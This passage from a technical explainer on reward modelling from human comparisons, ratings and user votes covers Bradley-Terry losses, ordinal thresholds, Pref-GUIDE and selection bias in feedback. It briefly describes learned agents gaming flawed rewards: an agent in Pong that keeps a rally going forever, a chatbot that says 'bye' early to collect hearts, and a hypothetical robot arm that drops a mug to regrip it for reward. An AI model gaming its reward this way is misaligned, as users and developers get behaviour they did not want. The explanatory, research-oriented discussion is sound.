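$$P(A \succ B) = \int e^{-(u-r_A)}\,\exp\!\big(-e^{-(u-r_A)}\big)\,\exp\!\big(-e^{-(u-r_B)}\big)\,du = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

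In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores. A lead of 3 points gives A a 95.3 percent chance of being preferred, whether the scores are 5 and 2 or 105 and 102.

Normally distributed errors lead to a different formula, the Thurstone model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives both models and attributes the popularity of Bradley-Terry to a better empirical fit and easier mathematics. For most pairs, the two models give nearly the same probabilities. If their error distributions have the same spread, a response with a lead of 3 is chosen 95.3 percent of the time under Bradley-Terry and 95.1 percent under Thurstone. At a lead of 8, however, Bradley-Terry gives about three wrong choices in 10,000, while Thurstone gives about five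 in a million.

Sun and colleagues attribute the randomness to differences between annotators. Each annotator judges consistently but has personal biases, and each pair goes to a randomly chosen annotator. The same formula also describes a single annotator whose judgments of the same pair vary, and the recorded choices look alike in both cases.

### The loss and its gradient

In the simplest reward model, the score is a weighted sum of features, $\hat r = w \cdot \phi$. The predicted probability that A wins is then $p = \sigma(w \cdot \Delta\phi)$, where $\Delta\phi = \phi_A - \phi_B$ is the difference between the two lists of features. If the annotator chose A, the loss is $-\log p$, which is near zero when the model expected that choice and large when it did not. Since the derivative of $\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, the gradient is

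$$\nabla_w\big(-\log p\big) = -(1-p)\,\Delta\phi$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so it adds a multiple of $(1-p)\,\Delta\phi$ to them. This is logistic regression on feature differences.

For example, we can compare two clips of the robot arm on two features, progress towards the shelf and number of collisions, whose current weights are 2 and −1. In clip A, the arm makes 3 units of progress and collides once, while in clip B it makes 1 unit of progress and has no collisions.

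| | Segment A | Segment B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress (weight 2) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Collisions (weight −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The model predicts a preference for A with probability $\sigma(3) = 0.953$. If the annotator chooses A, the update is $0.047 \times (2, 1)$, or about $(0.095, 0.047)$, and with a step size of 1 the weights become 2.095 and −0.953. The penalty for collisions shrinks slightly because the winning clip contained one. A single comparison can't show whether the annotator valued the progress or didn't mind the collision, so the update raises both weights. A second pair with equal progress and unequal collisions would change only the collision weight.

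If the annotator chooses B instead, the update is $-0.953 \times (2, 1)$, about twenty times as large, and the weights drop to 0.095 and −1.953. Surprising labels change the weights the most, which is a problem when some of them are wrong.

Suppose many annotators compare the same two clips and a share $q$ of them choose A. The average gradient is $(p - q)\,\Delta\phi$, which is zero when the predicted probability $p$ equals the observed share $q$. The best score difference for this pair is therefore $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds of choosing A.

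### Scoring video clips with a neural network

A neural network can replace the weighted sum. For clips, it usually scores every step, and the clip's score is the total:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in A} \hat r(s_t, a_t) - \sum_{t \in B} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

The factor $1-p$ stays the same, but $\Delta\phi$ becomes the difference between the gradients of the step scores, summed over each clip. Each comparison therefore raises the score of every step in the preferred clip and lowers the score of every step in the other, which is a crude way to assign credit to individual steps.

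*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this method could train neural-network policies with a practical amount of human work. While the policy acted and learned from the current reward model, people compared pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on the comparisons so far.

Annotators compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the system discarded pairs marked "can't tell". Most annotators were contractors who were given a short description of the task, and they took three to five seconds per pair.

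Christiano and colleagues added to the basic loss in several ways. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons, normalised each model's output and averaged the results. They mostly asked people about pairs on which the models disagreed, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. In the example above, this assumption lowers the predicted preference for A from 0.953 to 0.907.

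On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents learned a good deal in most games but never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because the short clips were confusing. In the racing game Enduro, annotators rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent outperformed the same learning algorithm trained on the game's own score. The results with human feedback come from one run per task, so small differences are weak evidence.

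The method could also teach behaviour for which no reward function existed. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright.

Further experiments with simulated annotators tested individual parts of the method. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than fitting the true total reward of each clip by squared error. Those totals contained no human error, so the advantage can't come from people being better at comparing. Christiano and colleagues attribute the advantage to the rewards varying widely in size, which makes them hard to fit. On Atari, where the totals were reduced to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better. The model also learned more per comparison from clips than from single frames.

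Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly, because as the policy improves, it reaches situations that the early clips never showed. In Pong, this approach sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and that kept the same rally going forever.

### Scoring whole answers

For a chatbot, the reward model gives one score to a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, so there are no step scores to add up. The loss is still $-\log \sigma$ of the difference in scores, and the two answers being compared normally respond to the same prompt.

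The training procedure changed more. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe the usual pipeline as two successive steps: developers first train a reward model, or pick a public one, and then train the policy against it. This resembles the arrangement that failed in Pong. A language model, however, starts out able to write reasonable answers, and a penalty discourages it from moving far from that starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the objective as

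$$\hat r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, often the policy before reinforcement learning. The score is usually given at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies to each token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty for that token is $0.1 \times \log 2$, or about 0.07.

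In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the reward model's score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. Doubling the gain in score therefore took about four times the divergence.

Language-model data are also much sparser than the data for which statisticians developed Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public chatbot ranking that used 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models. Each model had more than 26,000 matches on average, so its score could be estimated directly from its wins and losses. In reward-model training, $N$ answers typically come with only $N/2$ comparisons, so each answer appears once, and the network has to score it using textual features it shares with other answers.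 Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions and with enough comparisons, the learned score differences approach the true ones. The guarantee is weaker for very unequal pairs, because when the predicted probability is near 100 percent, a tiny error in it corresponds to a large error in the score difference.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward, because adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards so that their average was zero.

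When a task can end early, the choice of zero point for the reward can reverse the goal. Suppose a robot arm loses 1 point per step until the mug is on the shelf, so finishing quickly is best. If we add 2 to every step, the arm gains 1 point per step instead and gets more reward the longer it delays. When two clips have the same number of steps, this shift raises both totals equally, so the predicted choices stay the same. The delay resembles the loops that over-generous trainers create, but here the annotators made no mistake.

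*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) reports that, without a fix for this problem, the standard method performed catastrophically in grid worlds with an end point, with both simulated and human preferences. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks. Another remedy is to collect comparisons that expose the shift, such as those between clips with different numbers of rewarded steps. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that adding clip pairs that reduce the problem led to near-optimal behaviour more often in all its datasets.

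A chatbot gets one score per answer, so a constant doesn't cause this harm. But if annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts, so a score of 3 for the kettle answer and 1 for a poem doesn't mean the kettle answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, advises judging a reward model by its predictions on new pairs and by the behaviour it produces, because its raw score is not an absolute measure of quality.

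If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of items, the loss doesn't determine how the scores of one group relate to those of the other. For example, if annotators prefer A to B and C to D but never compare across the two pairs, the scores of C and D can move up or down together without affecting the loss. Features shared by both groups can link their scores, but only if the comparisons determine the weights of those features. If both clips in every pair contain the same number of collisions, the loss doesn't depend on the collision weight, so the weight keeps its starting value.

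In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) turn this into a measurable quantity called connectivity. It is low when two reward models can agree on the compared pairs and still score the test answers very differently. They trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four versions on pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets. Another reward model supplied the test labels.

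| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Correct on test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets have low connectivity, which makes sense because they concentrate on safety while the test pairs cover general requests. SHP did better than both despite smaller score gaps. But connectivity doesn't fully explain the results, since SHP has the highest connectivity but not the best result. Four datasets are also too few to establish a pattern.

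Sun and colleagues tried to link prompts directly by comparing answers to different prompts. In their simulations this improved the reward models, especially when the two answers to a single prompt were similar. But their simulated annotator only had to compare two noisy scores, whereas a person would have to decide whether an answer about a kettle is better than a poem.

Finally, comparisons don't determine the scale unless the size of the errors is known. Weights of $(2, -1)$ with a typical error of 1 predict the same choices as weights of $(4, -2)$ with a typical error of 2. Bradley-Terry fixes the error scale at 1. This affects training, because doubling every score in the KL-penalised objective has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

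If annotators never make mistakes, their comparisons can fail to show the relative sizes of the score differences. Knox and colleagues give an example with a safe action that always earns 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to earn a prize or −10. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. An annotator who compares outcomes without error ranks the prize first, 0 second and −10 last in both cases, so the labels are the same. The method needs annotators to be inconsistent, and more so when two options are close in value.

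### Disagreement as a sign of closeness

The best score difference equals the log-odds of the choice, so an even split gives 0, a 60 to 40 split gives 0.4, and a 99 to 1 split gives 4.6. If everyone chooses A, no finite difference is large enough, and training keeps pushing the scores apart until something else stops it.

The formula is right only if annotators disagree because the two clips have similar rewards. They may also disagree because a clip is hard to follow, they are tired, or two groups of annotators want different things. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't reveal such a mixture of groups. In all these cases, the reward model learns a small difference in reward between the clips, even if each annotator has a strong preference.

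*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that a single score per answer cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A to B, 70 percent prefer B to C, and 70 percent prefer C to A. If annotators see the three pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the observed choices. Frequently compared pairs count for more, so the ranking can depend on which pairs the developers show most often. If annotators see A and B ten times as often as the other two pairs, the model ranks A first, C second and B third, and predicts the wrong majority for both of the rarer pairs. More labels don't fix this mismatch. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities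 were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average when preferences didn't fit the model, compared with 2.8 points when they did.

Choice frequencies can also mislead when behaviour varies, because they reflect how often one policy does better than another but not by how much. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an artificial example in which one policy scores 1 in 70 percent of its attempts and 0 in the rest, while another always scores 0.85. The first policy wins 70 percent of the comparisons, so Bradley-Terry ranks it higher even with infinite data, although its average score is only 0.7.

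Near-unanimous agreement also leaves the strength of a preference unclear. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two improvements that nearly everyone would choose: correcting an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice. Bradley-Terry would assign both the same large difference in reward. To measure strength of preference directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected over 25,000 judgements.

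They offer three pieces of evidence against using choices to measure strength. The first is that the stated amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence, because Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution only for the errors on a given pair, not for the true differences across pairs.

They also trained one model on the amounts and another on plain choices. On new pairs, the first model predicted the amounts with 56 percent lower squared error than the second. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since the first model was trained on the quantity being tested and the scale of the second model's scores is arbitrary.

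The third result is more convincing. Annotators compared two chatbots that differed on only three prompts, first on each prompt and then overall. A method that used the amounts picked the chatbot they preferred overall in 90 percent of 401 cases. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on choices with a Bradley-Terry loss and no separate reward model, did so in 83 percent. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the method that used the amounts picked the preferred chatbot 92 percent of the time and DPO 33 percent. DPO had only one plain choice per prompt, so it could not infer the strength of a preference from how often each response was chosen. The experiment therefore mainly shows that such data lack information about strength. Most real preference datasets also contain only one choice per pair.

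### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that many uses don't need accurate score differences. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a language model writes $N$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Any reward model that puts the answers in the right order leads to the same choice, whether the scores are 5, 2 and 1 or 500, 3 and 2.

They therefore propose a simpler method, which splits up each pair, labels the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label of a single answer. The reward is the classifier's log-odds of "winner". Pukdee and colleagues show that if the winning and losing answers to a prompt are independent of each other, the Bradley-Terry score is the logarithm of how much more common an answer is among winners than among losers. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of winners and losers would give the same quantity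 as its log-odds.

In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels grew. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. However, all the annotators were simulated, and the only test was best-of-$N$, which depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses.

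*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that if the learned reward ranks answers correctly, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective improves on the reference model. The proof doesn't cover how large the improvement is or how long training takes to reach it.

Razin and colleagues show that policy training can be very slow even when the reward model ranks answers perfectly. The policy learns from differences in score, so it hardly changes if the answers it is likely to write all score nearly the same. In their main experiment, an existing reward model served as the true reward. They made a copy that ranked every pair identically but separated the answers less, and brought all the reward models to a common scale. The copy improved the policy much more slowly than learned reward models that ranked at most 66 percent of the policy's own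 answer pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned model even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. This advantage disappeared with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

Differences in score also matter when a policy can't improve everywhere at once. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the best policy from choices alone. Their proof uses two people who agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most, so they produce identical data but want different chatbots. The Bradley-Terry model supplies score differences, but these lead to the right trade-off only if choice frequencies reflect importance.

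When Whitfill and Slocum trained chatbots on their human data, DPO produced the preferred answer in 51.1 percent of cases and the method that used amounts did so in 51.6 percent. Weighting the cases by the stated amounts raised these figures to 52.8 and 56.7 percent. DPO did better where the answers differed only in style. The annotators reported that naming an amount made each judgement take about 6 to 10 percent longer.

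## Turning ratings and votes into targets

A person can rate a behaviour, or give it a thumbs up or down, without seeing a second one to compare it with. This suits someone watching a live robot or a user who has received one answer. As White, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ratings can also show that two clips are both bad, whereas someone comparing them can only pick the less bad one. However, a rating depends on what the person means by a 4, so the designer has to make an assumption about the scale.

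### Three targets for a single judgement

Regression uses the rating $h$ itself as the target and penalises the squared error:

$$\ell = (\hat r(x,y) - h)^2$$

If several people rate the same answer, the best score is their average rating. Averaging treats all steps on the scale as equal. A 1 and a 5 give the same average as two 3s, and an improvement from 1 to 2 counts as much as one from 4 to 5.

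Classification suits a thumb, with $h = 1$ for up and $h = 0$ for down. The model predicts the probability of a thumbs-up, $p = \sigma(\hat r(x,y))$, and the loss is the binary cross-entropy:

$$\ell = -h\log p - (1-h)\log(1-p)$$

If 80 percent of votes on an answer are positive, the best score is the log-odds, $\log 4$ or about 1.4. This method makes no assumption about the distance between grades, but it assumes that all raters draw the line between good and bad in the same place. Designers can also reduce five-point ratings to two classes, for instance by counting 4 and 5 as good, but the model can't learn the difference between a 4 and a 5.

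Votes on good and bad answers can be flipped at different rates. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) write $\mu$ for the chance that a good answer gets a thumbs-down and $\nu$ for the chance that a bad one gets a thumbs-up. If a share $q$ of votes would be positive without errors, the observed share is $(1-\mu-\nu)q + \nu$. With $\mu = 0.05$ and $\nu = 0.2$, an answer that would get 90 percent positive votes without errors gets 87.5 percent, and one that would get 30 percent gets 42.5 percent. The errors narrow the gap between the two answers but don't change their order, as long as both flip rates are the same for every answer. Pan and colleagues argue that the rates usually vary from answer to answer.

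An ordinal model assumes only that the grades are in order, and learns the distances between them. It places thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \dots$ along the score axis, and the probability of a rating of $k$ or lower is $\sigma(\zeta_k - \hat r)$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rating that the person gave:

$$\ell = -\log\big[\sigma(\zeta_k - \hat r) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - \hat r)\big]$$

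The lowest rating has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper one. Suppose the thresholds between the five ratings are −2, −1, 0.5 and 3. An answer with a score of 1 gets a 4 with probability 0.50, a 3 with probability 0.26 and a 5 with probability 0.12. These annotators rarely give a 5, so the model predicts one only at a much higher score, whereas regression would have treated the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the others.

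### Different scales and drifting standards

Suppose Ana rates answers between 3 and 5 on a ten-point scale, while Ben rates similar answers between 7 and 9. If Ana sees mostly plain text and Ben mostly tables, a regression on their ratings will score tables about four points higher, although neither prefers tables. The usual fix is to normalise each person's ratings by subtracting that person's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. But this also removes real differences in quality, so if the answers Ana saw really were worse than Ben's, the two sets will look equally good. Normalisation works best when everyone judges a similar mix of answers.

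White and colleagues adjust the thresholds instead. Their method sorts the rated clips by predicted return and sets the thresholds so that each grade contains as many clips as the person assigned to it. If someone calls seven of ten clips "bad" and three "good", the threshold falls between the seventh and eighth lowest predictions. A stricter person therefore gets a higher threshold, and the predicted returns can stay the same.

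In tests with simulated annotators, the best number of grades depended on the task. For a simulated two-legged walker, five or six grades worked better than comparisons. For a four-legged robot, two or three grades worked better than comparisons, but adding more made the results worse. White and colleagues suspect this happened because the simulated annotators' grades were evenly spaced.

Neither repair helps when a person's standards change during a session. A trainer might rate the robot arm's first shaky lift 0.6 out of 1, then rate a smoother lift eight minutes later only 0.2 because they now expect the arm to get the mug to the shelf. Both ratings come from the same person, so subtracting that person's mean from each still leaves the shaky lift with the higher score.

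### Pref-GUIDE: comparing ratings within five seconds

Ji and Chen found signs of drift in the ratings from GUIDE's 50 participants. Nearly identical clips from different moments of a session often had very different ratings, especially in the two maze games. Random errors could also produce this pattern, so it does not prove drift.

Pref-GUIDE assumes that a person's standards stay roughly constant for five seconds. It converts the ratings into comparisons as follows:

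1. Take ten consecutive clips, which cover about five seconds, and form all 45 possible pairs.
2. Label the clip with the higher rating as preferred. If the ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the range, or 0.1 on GUIDE's scale from −1 to 1, record a tie with the label 0.5.
3. Move the window forward by one clip and repeat.
4. Train a separate Bradley-Terry reward model for each person.

At two clips per second, a ten-minute session gives about 1,200 ratings and 54,000 labelled pairs. Only about 10,800 of the pairs are distinct, because the windows overlap. Neighbouring clips share nine windows, while clips nine places apart share only one, so the closest pairs influence training most.

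The method discards the size of any rating gap above the tie limit, so gaps of 0.12 and 1.5 produce the same label. It also never directly compares the start of a session with the end. The model can relate distant moments only through chains of overlapping windows and through features the clips share.

A further stage combines the 50 models by vote. Each model scores both clips in a pair, including pairs from other people's sessions, and votes for the one it scores higher or for a tie. The average vote becomes a new label. If 30 models vote for A, 10 for B and 10 for a tie, the label is $(30 + 5)/50 = 0.7$. A final reward model then learns from these labels.

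Ji and Chen tested the method on GUIDE's bowling game and its two maze games, Find Treasure and Hide and Seek. People guided the agents for five minutes in bowling and ten in the mazes. The agents then trained for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 in the mazes, with a reward model in place of the person. The baseline was GUIDE's own reward model, which was fitted to the ratings by regression.

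The single-person version beat regression in all three games for the 15 participants with the highest cognitive test scores, but across all 50 participants it did slightly worse than regression in Find Treasure. Converting ratings to comparisons removes slow drift, but it doesn't help much if a person's ratings are unreliable from one second to the next.

The voting version did best in every game, for both groups. In the mazes it even beat a reward that experts wrote by hand, based on distance and explored area. Training one model on everyone's comparisons worked better than voting in bowling but worse in the mazes. Replacing the average vote with a majority label also worsened results, presumably because the label is the same for a 26 to 24 split as for a unanimous vote.

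Removing either the five-second window or the tie rule lowered performance, which is better evidence for Pref-GUIDE's assumptions than the similar clips that received different ratings. Still, Pref-GUIDE used the same window length and tie limit for everyone, and Ji and Chen suggest that a short warm-up could be used to set them for each person.

### Ratings against comparisons on the same answers

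Pref-GUIDE succeeded with comparisons, but regression on carefully collected ratings can work just as well. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and comparisons for the same pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale, then marked the better one as slightly better, better or much better. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, regression on the helpfulness ratings reached 93.0 percent and a plain Bradley-Terry model 91.5 percent. Starting from the regression model and then training on graded comparisons gave 93.7 percent, though the differences among the three are small.

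The two kinds of judgement also contain different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. Comparisons derived from the ratings would have lost those preferences, and the researchers found such comparisons less useful for training in early experiments.

The annotators could not call two answers equally good, because the researchers wanted them to look closely for differences. The researchers dropped any pair whose average preference rounded to zero, which removed 22 percent of the data. Dropping these pairs avoids training on arbitrary labels, but it also removes the evidence that the two answers are about equally good. Counting such a pair as half a vote for each answer, as Christiano and colleagues did with ties, would train the reward model to give the two answers closer scores.

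### Using the strength of a preference

There are three common ways to adapt the Bradley-Terry loss to graded comparisons, all with values that the designer sets by hand. In the table, $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's:

| Method | Loss when A is preferred | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$ | Asks for a larger lead when the preference is stronger |
| Scaling | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | Counts a strong preference as several ordinary ones |
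| Soft label | $-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | Aims for a particular lead, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |

Suppose A already leads by 3 and annotators call it much better, with $m = 3$. The plain loss would push the scores apart with a gradient of 0.047. Scaling triples this to 0.14, while the margin raises it to 0.5 because a lead of 3 only just meets the margin. A soft label of 0.95 sets a target lead of 2.9, so it would pull the scores slightly closer together. The same grade can have different effects, and the annotators' answers don't show which is right.

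When annotators record only which answer is better, a designer can estimate how strong the preference is. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same choices, averaged the score difference between the two answers across the models, and used that average to set margins or soft labels. This needs no extra human work, but any bias the ten models share passes into the new targets.

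Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replace the hand-set values with an ordinal model of the score difference. With seven grades, from "much worse" through "about equal" to "much better", six thresholds divide the possible differences into seven intervals. The probability of a grade whose interval runs from $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ to $\zeta_{\text{high}}$ is

$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - \Delta)$$

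and the loss is again its negative logarithm. With only two grades and a threshold at zero, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Gradient descent trains the thresholds and the reward model together. To keep the thresholds in order, the method writes the gaps between them as exponentials, which are always positive: $\zeta_1 = e^{\alpha_1}$, $\zeta_2 = \zeta_1 + e^{\alpha_2}$, and so on. The most successful version mirrors these values for the negative grades, so that "A is much better than B" means the same as "B is much worse than A", and only three threshold parameters have to be learned.

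The thresholds also need a penalty on their size. If every score difference already lies in the correct interval, doubling all scores and thresholds makes the model more confident and lowers the loss, so training would keep increasing them without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues add $\lambda\lVert\zeta\rVert^2$ to the loss to prevent this. When the penalty was weak, the thresholds jumped suddenly during training, and the researchers avoided using models saved during those jumps.

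They compared the method with the three hand-set ones on two datasets and three language models. The RewardBench results, in percent, were:

| Dataset and language model | Learned thresholds | Margin | Scaling | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | **84.3** | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 77.9 | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** |
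| HelpSteer3, Llama | **80.7** | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 74.9 | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | **76.4** | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| Average | **78.5** | 75.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 |

Learned thresholds have the best average but come first in only three of the six cases. All runs used the same random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance. With learned thresholds, a designer doesn't have to guess which hand-set rule will suit a new dataset.

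The gain over binary labels was larger. With Llama and HelpSteer2, the ordinal model ranked 282 RewardBench pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for plain Bradley-Terry. Its average score gap on those mistakes was also smaller, at 0.5 instead of 3.8. Afsharrad and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign of better-calibrated confidence, but the penalty on the thresholds also keeps all scores small, so the raw gaps are not directly comparable.

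The ordinal model also predicted the annotators' grades better. On new HelpSteer2 pairs, its predictions were within one grade 72.5 percent of the time. The best model trained with a hand-set loss and given thresholds afterwards reached 48.7 percent. The thresholds therefore have to influence the scores during training.

### Votes from the few who vote

All these methods assume that someone has judged the behaviour, but most product users never do. Pan and colleagues explain that products rarely collect comparisons because users would have to stop and read several answers, whereas they can like or click on one answer during normal use. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a social chatbot, lists these user signals: thumbs, "love" reactions, written feedback and whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes.

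These signals are rare. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to about 0.1 percent of its messages. They trained a classifier to predict whether a message got a heart (1) or not (0), and raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10 percent. Raising the share adds about 4.7 to every log-odds score but doesn't change the order of the answers.

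Treating silence as 0 still ranks answers correctly if every satisfied user is equally likely to react, because the probability of a heart is then the probability of satisfaction times a constant. But the chance that a satisfied user reacts depends on the answer. Hearts were common in emotional conversations and often came at the end, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. A chatbot trained with a high weight on this reward model received 28 percent more hearts, but it also said "bye" in 2.8 percent of its messages, up from 0.7 percent, sometimes before the user had finished.

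Missing votes also distort estimates of overall quality. Suppose 80 percent of 10,000 kettle answers satisfy the user, but only 1 percent of satisfied users vote, compared with 10 percent of dissatisfied ones. The answers would get 80 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, an approval rate of 29 percent. The counts would be the same if half the answers were satisfactory and the voting rates were 1.6 and 4 percent. Collecting more votes of this kind wouldn't help us tell which case is true.

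In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated votes on answers with known quality scores to measure the problem. The plain approval rate was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. They then grouped conversations by topic and estimated quality and voting rates for each group. These quality estimates were still off by 22 to 33 points, but the error fell to between 4 and 13 points when they added rough outside knowledge of the voting rates. They suggest taking this knowledge from the operator's own voting statistics, but an operator can't tell from vote counts alone how often satisfied and dissatisfied users vote, as the kettle example shows.

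A reward model can account for silence in a similar way. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals such as copying an answer, where a positive signal requires that the user both likes the answer and is inclined to act. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate the probability $q$ that the user likes the answer and another to estimate the probability $t$ that the user would act on liking it. If nobody copies the answer, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

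$$\frac{q(1-t)}{1-qt}$$

and this becomes the training target instead of 0. With $q = 0.8$, the target is 0.78 if users rarely copy such answers ($t = 0.1$) but only 0.29 if they usually do ($t = 0.9$). Silence counts against an answer mainly where users would normally have reacted.

On three datasets with simulated copying, ImplicitRM explained 31, 52 and 79 percent of the variation in the true labels, compared with 12, 15 and 55 percent for a model that treated silence as dislike. The proof that its loss is unbiased requires the estimated probabilities to be correct, but copying data can't guarantee that they are, because the data depend only on the product $qt$. If 80 percent of users like an answer and 10 percent of those users would copy it, the copying rate is 8 percent, the same as if 10 percent liked it and 80 percent of those would copy it. Asking a random sample of users for a rating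 would help distinguish these cases, provided that most of the sample replies.

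## From a verdict on a whole trajectory to values for single steps

A person's judgement of a finished clip or answer doesn't identify which steps it was based on. But reinforcement learning works better when each action has its own reward, because with only a single number at the end, the policy has to learn by trial and error which actions led to it.

### Many step rewards fit the same judgement

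The usual reward model for clips gives every step a score, adds up the scores and fits only the totals to people's choices. Suppose the arm grips the mug, lifts it and puts it on the shelf, and an annotator prefers this clip to one with a total score of 2. Two reward models explain the choice equally well:

| | Grip | Lift | Put on shelf | Whole clip | Three grips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
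| Second model | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Both models predict the annotator's choice with probability $\sigma(5-2)$, or 95.3 percent, so the loss is the same for both. But they assign different rewards to an arm that keeps dropping the mug and gripping it again. If drops carry no penalty, three grips add up to a reward of 15 under the first model, and a policy trained on it learns to drop the mug so it can grip it again. The second model gives the same three grips a total of 3, which is less than it gives a delivery.

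Comparing the fumbling clip with the delivery would rule out the first model. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that enough comparisons would settle such questions throughout the task. With few comparisons, the choice among the reward functions that fit them is arbitrary, and the mistakes appear in situations outside the training data.

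Training still has to settle on one way of dividing the total score among the three steps. If each step had its own adjustable score, starting at zero, the gradient would raise all three equally and each would get a third of the total. A neural network uses the same parameters to score every step, so the split also depends on how similarly it represents the steps and which other clips contain them.

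### Crediting the steps that predict what follows

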